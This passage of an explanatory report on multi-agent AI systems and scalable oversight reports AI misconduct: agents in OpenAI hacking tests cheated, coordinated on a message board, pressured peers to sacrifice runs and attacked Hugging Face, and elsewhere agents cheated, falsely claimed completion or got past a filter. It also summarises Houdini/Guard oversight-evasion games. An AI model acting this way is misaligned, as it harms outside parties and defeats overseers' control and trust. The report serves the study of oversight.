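One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having a safety lead helped mainly by getting the testing and fixing done. The other remedy was a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. It didn't increase testing, but it probably made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. Using both was the most reliable remedy.

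Reviewing each agent's work did not close the gap on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem, wherever it came from, did not close it either. Giving much the same responsibility to a single programmer worked far better. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a team must both know the overall safety goal and have the authority to pursue it.

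The evidence for the remedy is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. A language model with access to each run's results labelled whether the agents had tested the program or ignored a problem. On the news task, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The combined remedy brought most models close to the single agent on that task, though it left Opus 4.6 about 8 points behind. An independent ethics lead also helped the consulting teams, at least with Opus 4.1. The tests covered only Claude models, so a safety lead might work less well with others.

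A company can appoint a safety lead only if it runs the whole team of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

### When a team is no better than one agent

Teams use more computing time than single agents and do not always produce better work. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini was much more effective alone, because in a team it often failed at basic tasks such as sending emails in the right format.

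Better communication would not solve every problem. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues found that teams with a central coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which is easy to split into parts. But on a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

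A group can show synergy (information that its members carry only together) without doing better than one agent. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes experiments in which each agent in a group of ten proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

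Suppose the target is 37 and all ten agents say 4. The total is 40, which is too high. If they all go down to 3, the total is 30, which is too low, and they can go back and forth forever. They can reach 37 only by choosing different numbers, for example if seven say 4 and three say 3. A single agent choosing the total itself could find any target up to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range of possible numbers each time.

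Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under three sets of instructions. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also had a personality and a life story, and the agents settled into more distinct habits, with some consistently guessing lower than others. The agents in the remaining groups had personalities and were also told to think about what the others might do. Their guesses complemented each other better, but none of the instructions significantly changed how often the groups succeeded.

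The evidence for synergy comes mostly from pooling the groups. On one of the main tests, the combined result was very strong, but only about 3.5 per cent of groups showed a significant result individually, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, probably because the agents needed to agree on the goal while doing different things to reach it. Riedl and Rosas argue that perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information, so a team made from a single model needs something to make its members differ.

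In earlier trials of the game with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Agents running on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to work out what the rest of the group would do.

These groups exceeded the sum of their parts by a formal measure, but they struggled with a game that one agent could win easily. The game was difficult only because the researchers had divided the task, and the synergy came from that difficulty.

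### Conventions and majorities

Groups of language models can also settle on a convention that nobody chose for them, as Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* in 2025. The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. Both agents gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the whole group came to use one name.

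The groups could also consistently favour certain names when the individual agents showed no preference. Suppose agents are equally likely to start with name A or name B, but after a failed match they give up A slightly more readily than B. Testing agents singly would show no bias, because the difference appears only after a failure. Over many rounds, the group would settle on B much more often than on A. Ashery and colleagues also found that a determined minority could get the rest of the group to adopt a different name.

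Conformity can even turn a group against its members' own preference. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, ranging from immigration policy to cats versus dogs. In a typical experiment, the group was 50 copies of the same model. One agent at a time saw a list of the others' opinions and stated its own. The agents gave no arguments and had no memory of earlier rounds.

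For almost every model and pair of opinions, one formula described the probability P that an agent would choose opinion A:

P = ½·(1 + tanh(β·(m + h)))

Here m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, so it runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures how much they prefer A to begin with. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that also runs from −1 to 1. With β set to 2, the formula gives:

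| Preference for A | Chance of choosing A if the group is evenly split | Chance of choosing A if 45 of 50 support B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (h = 0.1) | 60% | 6% |
| Strong (h = 0.4) | 83% | 17% |

When 45 of the 50 agents support B, the other 10 per cent support A. If the preference for A is weak, only 6 per cent of new choices go to A, so its support shrinks and the group stays with B. If the preference is strong, 17 per cent of new choices go to A, so its support grows until most of the group has switched. At this level of conformity, a group can get stuck on B only if h is below about 0.27.

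De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for each model and pair of opinions. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the side they would normally reject for more than 60 per cent of the pairs, and groups of GPT-5-mini agents could for about 30 per cent. Other opinions were much more stable. For example, groups of Gemma agents always returned to favouring renewable energy, however many agents started out in favour of fossil fuels.

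The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 of these stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the opposite opinion, and the group stayed there after they left. On renewable energy, the effect of even 225 stubborn agents wore off after they left. In some cases, a stubborn minority of less than 10 per cent could be enough to change a group permanently. The group kept its new opinion even though no agent remembered how it had formed, just as a load carried by 80 ants keeps its direction while individual ants come and go.

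"Collective misalignment" is a strong name for this. A group counts as misaligned if it settles on a different opinion from the one it would choose after starting evenly split, even if the choice is as harmless as tea or coffee. The agents saw only the opinions of others, so they had little reason not to follow them. An agent with a task and evidence to examine might be harder to sway. But more advanced models in the study followed the majority more closely, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

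### When a group counts as one agent

People often talk as if a group had aims of its own, for instance when they say a country wants cheaper oil. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as one agent if treating it as a single rational actor pursuing some goal predicts what it does, even when circumstances change.

A simple example is a common training method that combines two programs, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how well each possible action will score, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose that going left scores 3 and going right scores 8. A good critic predicts 3 and 8, so the actor goes right. If someone swaps the scores, the critic learns to predict 8 and 3, and the actor goes left. The pair behaves like a single agent pursuing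 the highest actual score, although neither program has that aim.

Jørgensen and colleagues then tested the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results with a simpler model, in which each country was a single agent with the goal of maximising

U = A·q − B·q² − D·Q²

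q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The country benefits from polluting, but less and less as q rises, and it suffers from Q. A, B and D set the size of each effect.

When each country used median voting, this model's errors were 89 per cent smaller than those of a forecast that assumed nothing would change. When each country followed a citizen picked at random, the model's errors were 9 per cent larger than that forecast's. So changing the voting rule, with the same citizens, could make a country start or stop behaving like one agent.

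The researchers recognise a weakness in the definition. Even a brick could count as an agent, because any object can be described as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. They therefore distinguish trivial agents from non-trivial ones, which must respond to at least some changes. A non-trivial agent still doesn't need a mind, and the definition doesn't imply that a group is aware of its goal.

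This way of thinking helps explain the consulting teams' odd behavior. Someone trying to predict a team's proposals might do better by imagining one consultant who cared a lot about profit than by studying how the model behaves alone. This imaginary consultant's priorities came from how the team divided and combined its work, not from anyone's instructions.

### How the Hugging Face agents organised themselves

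In these experiments, researchers decided who could talk to whom. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 built an organisation that nobody had planned.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment but could remove non-public information from their report.

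On 8 July, OpenAI began a set of hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered in the process that other agents were running at the same time. One agent set up a shared message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

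About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They were mostly trying to get the scorer to pass them on tasks they couldn't complete.

Many agents were already trying to cheat before they found the message board, so the wish to cheat did not come from the group. But the group made them more capable. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar skill probably could not have reached alone.

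The group may also have made agents more willing to take part. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious. We can't tell how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own, because nobody ran the same tests without a message board. The agents on the board were also a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and many had reached the board by looking for a way to cheat.

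The agents on the message board went far outside their assigned task to help each other, whereas the agents in the sepsis teams ignored a problem because it lay outside theirs.

An agent that the investigators call PHASEONE[big] helped divide up the work. It had decided to delegate, and it sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The agents also used words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to avoid interfering with each other, but they still duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

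Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget and sometimes pressed them to volunteer. One told an agent that its score was already spoiled, so it had nothing to lose, while the experiment might save hundreds of others. In several cases, the volunteers' runs crashed or ended early, but the group learned something useful.

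Activity on the board peaked on 11 July and then declined. By the next morning, many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that would help them trick the scorer. The investigators attribute the decline to both factors, so it isn't clear how much losing the coordinators mattered by itself.

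### A colony or a tribe?

Ants recruit in much the same way, with scent trails that often grow stronger as more workers join. On the message board, each useful discovery gave newcomers another reason to stay and contribute. However, the group also grew because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, without knowing that they would join.

The sacrifices are similar too. A sterile worker ant loses little, in evolutionary terms, by dying for the colony, and the recruiters looked for agents whose own tasks were nearly out of budget or already spoiled. Unlike ants, though, the agents gave each other reasons to make the sacrifice and sometimes argued about them.

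Ant colonies have nothing like PHASEONE[big], since no ant assigns work to another, keeps track of who is doing what, or sends a third ant to find volunteers. The agents also had names, owners for shared equipment and rules about who could stop whom, so one reading of the incident is that they were a tribe rather than a swarm. This fits how they organised themselves, but perhaps not how well they knew each other, since no two had been in contact for more than five days. Tribes also usually have a common history, while these agents shared mainly their training and the kind of task they had been given.

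The distinction matters for stopping such a group. A colony can lose a hundred foragers and carry on, because its foragers are interchangeable. A group with coordinators might stop working without them, and there is a hint of this in the decline on 12 July. But the group might also replace them. During the attack, an agent that had made an important breakthrough quickly became a coordinator.

Several agents can also cause trouble without being organised. In the October 2026 incident involving agents at the Chinese technology company Tencent, there was no sign that the agents coordinated in real time. Agents that run on the same model can act alike without any contact because they can respond to the same situation in the same way. Cutting the links between agents would have kept those at OpenAI from dividing up their work, but it does not remove a harmful tendency that every copy already has.

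## Can people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves?

People often check work they could not have done. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but they can quickly confirm that 83 and 97 work by multiplying them. If checking an answer is generally easier than producing it, people could oversee AI systems far more capable than they are.

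Mathematicians can trust GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's conjecture because Lean checked every step. People only had to make sure that the statement in Lean was the one Erdős had meant.

### Where checking is as hard as producing

Suppose a program plans a round trip through ten towns and reports that it is 480 kilometres long. A person can check this by adding up ten distances. If the program also claims that no shorter trip exists, the obvious way to check is to measure the other 181,439 possible trips. A claim that an agent will never deceive its users is like the claim about the shortest trip, because a single exception makes it false.

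Other work is hard to check because nobody agrees on what a good answer looks like. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually corrected them. Researchers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe may have less time to discover their mistake.

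Deception makes checking harder still, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that errors can escape notice even without deception. Imagine that a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and human reviewers catch 90. Training on the reviewers' approval discourages those 90 and leaves the other 10, or even rewards them. The model's work improves, but the reviewers miss all the mistakes that remain.

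An organisation may also skip checks it could make. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and notes that cost or negligence can widen this gap.

### What holds firms and states

Companies and governments can do things that none of their members could do alone, yet they usually answer to shareholders who don't go through the accounts line by line and voters who don't read every regulation. The Internet Governance Project points out that markets, laws and bureaucracies have coordinated people for centuries without anyone directly controlling the result, and that public policy can still correct them when enough people dislike the outcome. It treats AI as a recent addition to these systems.

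A company answers to its owners because they can replace its directors, and to the courts because they can seize its assets and jail its managers. A government that loses an election usually leaves office, partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to serve it if it stayed.

These restraints depend on people. A company needs employees to carry out an illegal plan, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. In the consulting experiments with Claude agents, however, the rest of the team worked around an agent that refused. An agent also has no property to lose and no reason to fear prison. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that norms, reputation and law give people reasons for restraint, while agents so far have no such "social fabric".

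The company that runs the agents does have property, so the law can still restrain them indirectly. A large enough fine gives the company a strong reason to control its agents, but not a way to do it. A lawsuit can also take years, while the intrusion at Hugging Face was over in about two and a half days.

The record with companies is not entirely reassuring either. In the early 19th century, the East India Company ruled much of India with an army of about a quarter of a million men. Parliament passed its first law to restrain the company in 1773, but took over its government of India only in 1858, after a major rebellion. Parliament could do this because it was still stronger than the company and the company's directors lived in Britain. People might have neither advantage over a very capable AI system.

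The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* advises against basing arguments on analogies with human society, since AI may soon develop in ways that have little to do with how people behave. Still, company audits suggest one practical approach. Auditors can check a large company because they are about as skilled as its accountants, so the obvious auditor for a very capable AI is another AI, provided that people can trust it.

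### Weak overseers and strong systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. If one debater claims to have found the shortest trip through ten towns, the other can refute this by producing a shorter one, and the judge only has to add up the distances. Debate can therefore make a hard-to-check claim easy to check.

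Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate as a method of oversight in 2024, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two language models argued for different answers and quoted from the story. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Their only disadvantage was that they couldn't read the story. Debate had mixed results when Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges and gave them all the information. Overseeing a more capable system will often be more like Kenton's test than Khan's.

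Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried another approach in 2023. They trained a strong model on answers from a weak one, mistakes included, to see whether it would learn only to copy its teacher. They measured the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60 per cent and a strong model trained on correct answers scores 80 per cent, the gap between them is 20 points. A strong model that scores 70 per cent after training on the weak model's answers has recovered half of that gap. In the experiments, GPT-4 trained on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2 performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Its earlier training had apparently helped it avoid copying some of the weaker model's errors. This was encouraging, but GPT-4 had no incentive to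 conceal anything from the weaker model.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did give the stronger model something to hide. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

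where H and G are the two players' ratings at that game. Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it 1 chance in 11.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. This let them estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the original overseer:

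| Game | What the Houdini does | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues for an answer before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who are trying to vote it out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than it is because a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin, while a Guard playing at random in the other three games would almost never win. The estimates generally get worse as the capability gap widens.

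Some of the detailed results were encouraging. In Debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

The games were also simple. The researchers told the models to act as villains, many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and in Wargames a third model decided what happened. The percentages show how much the outcome depends on the task, but given these simplifications, they are not forecasts of how real oversight will go.

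### Overseeing in steps

People might not have to oversee a very capable system directly. They could check a slightly stronger AI, use it to check a stronger one, and so on. The figures in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

Whether steps help depends on who has the advantage when both sides are equally capable. Suppose an overseer as capable as the system it checks would lead by 600 points at the game, both sides' ratings rise one for one with general ability, and the system is 600 points more capable than the overseer. Direct oversight is then an even contest. With three steps of 200 points each, the overseer leads by 400 points at each step and wins with probability 10/11. All three steps have to succeed, so the overall chance is (10/11)³, or about 75 per cent.

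But if equally capable players are evenly matched, direct oversight across the same gap succeeds 3 per cent of the time and oversight in three steps succeeds only 1.4 per cent of the time, because each added step is another chance to fail. Oversight in steps therefore needs tasks that favour the overseer, such as checking a computer-readable proof.

### AI researchers that repair other models

In an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrain smaller models to reduce ten known faults. These included deception, giving in to users who are wrong, and leaking private information.

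Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result on a forum where the other agents could build on it. The score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, counted as 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score is zero, so an agent could not do well by ignoring one of the tests. The researchers also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

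For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents also beat people, though the comparison was unfair. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method for one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults that people worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass that mark. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

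In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as overseer by writing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model that Anthropic released. The gap in ability was tiny, at 158 points to 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the score on this audit, which the main experiments had kept back as a final test. The result is promising, but it provides little evidence about overseeing a far more capable system.

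### Can people trust the helpers?

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods they reported involved cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the model that cheated and the model that confirmed the suspected cases, so the 2.4 per cent would leave out any trick it tends to overlook. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

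AI systems also cheat more often when a task is very hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 per cent of the time.

The ten faults were a favourable choice because good tests for them already exist. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the step after such tests, when someone has to decide whether the combined results show that a new system is safe. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared mistaken assumption makes all five tests useless, the chance of missing the model rises to just over 1 in 10, even though each test looks as good as before.

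AI helpers are more likely to make the same mistakes, because many are copies of one model. They can also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the test is about.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Developers could train AI helpers on tasks that people can check and hope that good behavior carries over to the rest, or they could break hard tasks into parts that people can check. Neither approach is ready, because nobody can confirm by looking at the work that the good behavior has carried over, and checking the parts separately doesn't reveal an assumption they all share.

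### Rules for a whole population of agents

Even good oversight of each AI system would not cover what many systems do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. To write a financial report, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse them, and a coordinator could combine the results. If such a network gradually became able to do almost anything, no test of a single model would reveal it. The paper therefore proposes watching for groups that routinely solve problems their members cannot solve alone, and for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information over long periods.

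One proposal has four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. These markets would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would approve their code, payments and messages before these affected the real world.

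This would make many accidents less serious, but it brings back the problem of checking. A person who has to approve thousands of payments a day will soon approve them without looking. Companies also want agents because they can act in the real world. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that if safety certification makes an agent slower and more expensive, customers may choose one without it.

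Bariach and Law illustrate this with a fleet of 100 fishing boats that receives a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that ignore the warning catch all the fish. Next time, fewer boats will turn back. Training more agents to behave like the 90 doesn't solve the problem, because some agents will always be careless or malicious. Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

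A fine could work for the boats. If a catch is worth $10,000 and the harbour authority identifies one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $50,000 for ignoring the warning to lose money on average. If it identifies only one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $1 million. Penalizing agents would require a reliable way to trace each agent to a person or company that can pay, since an operator can delete an agent and start another in seconds.

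A simpler proposal is to limit the number of agents. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants to outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. The number of pairs that could converse does grow fast, from 45 among ten agents to 719,400 among 1,200.

But counting agents is a poor way to measure the danger. The sepsis teams that missed so many patients had only nine members, which is within Davenport's limit. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to be a team, so a limit on team size would not have covered them until they found each other. The same limit would have ruled out useful work, such as OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Limiting which agents can communicate and what they can reach would address the danger more directly.

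### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Stopping a system takes less understanding than overseeing its work. Draft guidance from the Reserve Bank of India, which the Hindustan Times describes, would require banks to be able to override or switch off their AI models. It is harder for a developer to stop work on the models that its business depends on, but both OpenAI and Anthropic did some of this in 2026:

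| Announced | What the company stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind | The pause on release training lasted two weeks; the large run restarted on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | The pause on riskier training lasted several weeks |
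| By 25 September | OpenAI: other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models | OpenAI made a restart conditional on extra safeguards |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause followed a 20 September incident in which an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

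The Hindustan Times complains that AI companies call for a slowdown but "never seem to follow through themselves". That is too harsh, since the pauses these companies have made take time and cost money in a very competitive business. The pauses also show that people at these companies could still stop the work when they decided to.

However, the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. The agent that got past the filter did so only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run. Two weeks may be enough to fix a faulty test environment, but not to find out why a model behaves as it does.

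A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind its rivals. In September, Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation to set the pace of development. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The leaders of Finland and Norway went further in a joint declaration calling for a legal ban on releasing systems that fail safety and control tests. David Krueger, a safety researcher quoted in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, runs a group that wants a moratorium on AI development.

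### Do machines need aims of their own to be dangerous?

The Internet Governance Project rejects the idea that people could lose control to machines. It was replying to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had warned that people may soon share the planet with minds that care less about us than we cared about mammoths. The Project argues that machines don't care about anything, and that people set machines' objectives, supply their electricity and can switch them off. It says a machine could defy its program only if it were alive, meaning able to maintain and reproduce itself without human help. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the Project holds those who built and deployed it responsible.

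The points about responsibility and electricity are right. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test, an objective people had given them. They did not have to be alive or defy a program to attack it, and like Wiener's bottle factory, they had no aims of their own.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, make a subtler sceptical argument. They think the idea of a rogue superintelligence contradicts itself, because a truly general intelligence would notice when following an instruction had become absurd and would stop to question it. Language models, they argue, cannot do this and only continue whatever story they are in. They therefore see the Hugging Face attack as evidence of the limits of AI's intelligence, though they accept that such systems are still risky.

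This is a plausible account of some incidents, but it gives little reason to expect that more intelligence will remove the danger. Intelligent people often think carefully about a harmful plan and go ahead with it. A system that never questions its plans can also be very hard to stop if it is good at carrying them out.

Stuart Russell thinks people have already begun to lose control of AI. He said in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure during the Hugging Face incident, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

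Tegmark, who is also one of Engels's co-authors, wants regulators to treat the risk as they treat the risk of a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, with a number and a limit. Engels and colleagues write p for the probability that people lose control permanently in one attempt to oversee a more powerful system. If p is the same every time, the chance of still having control after n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

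This falls below one half after seven attempts if p is 10 per cent, and after 69 if p is 1 per cent. If each new generation of AI counts as one attempt and a new generation arrives every six months, seven attempts take three and a half years and 69 take more than 34 years.

Nobody has measured p. Engels and colleagues report that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible, that Amodei put it at 10 to 20 per cent in 2023, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks losing control is the likely outcome. The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same as systems improve, which it may not. But for any given p, releasing a new generation once a year instead of twice would double the time to find better methods of oversight.
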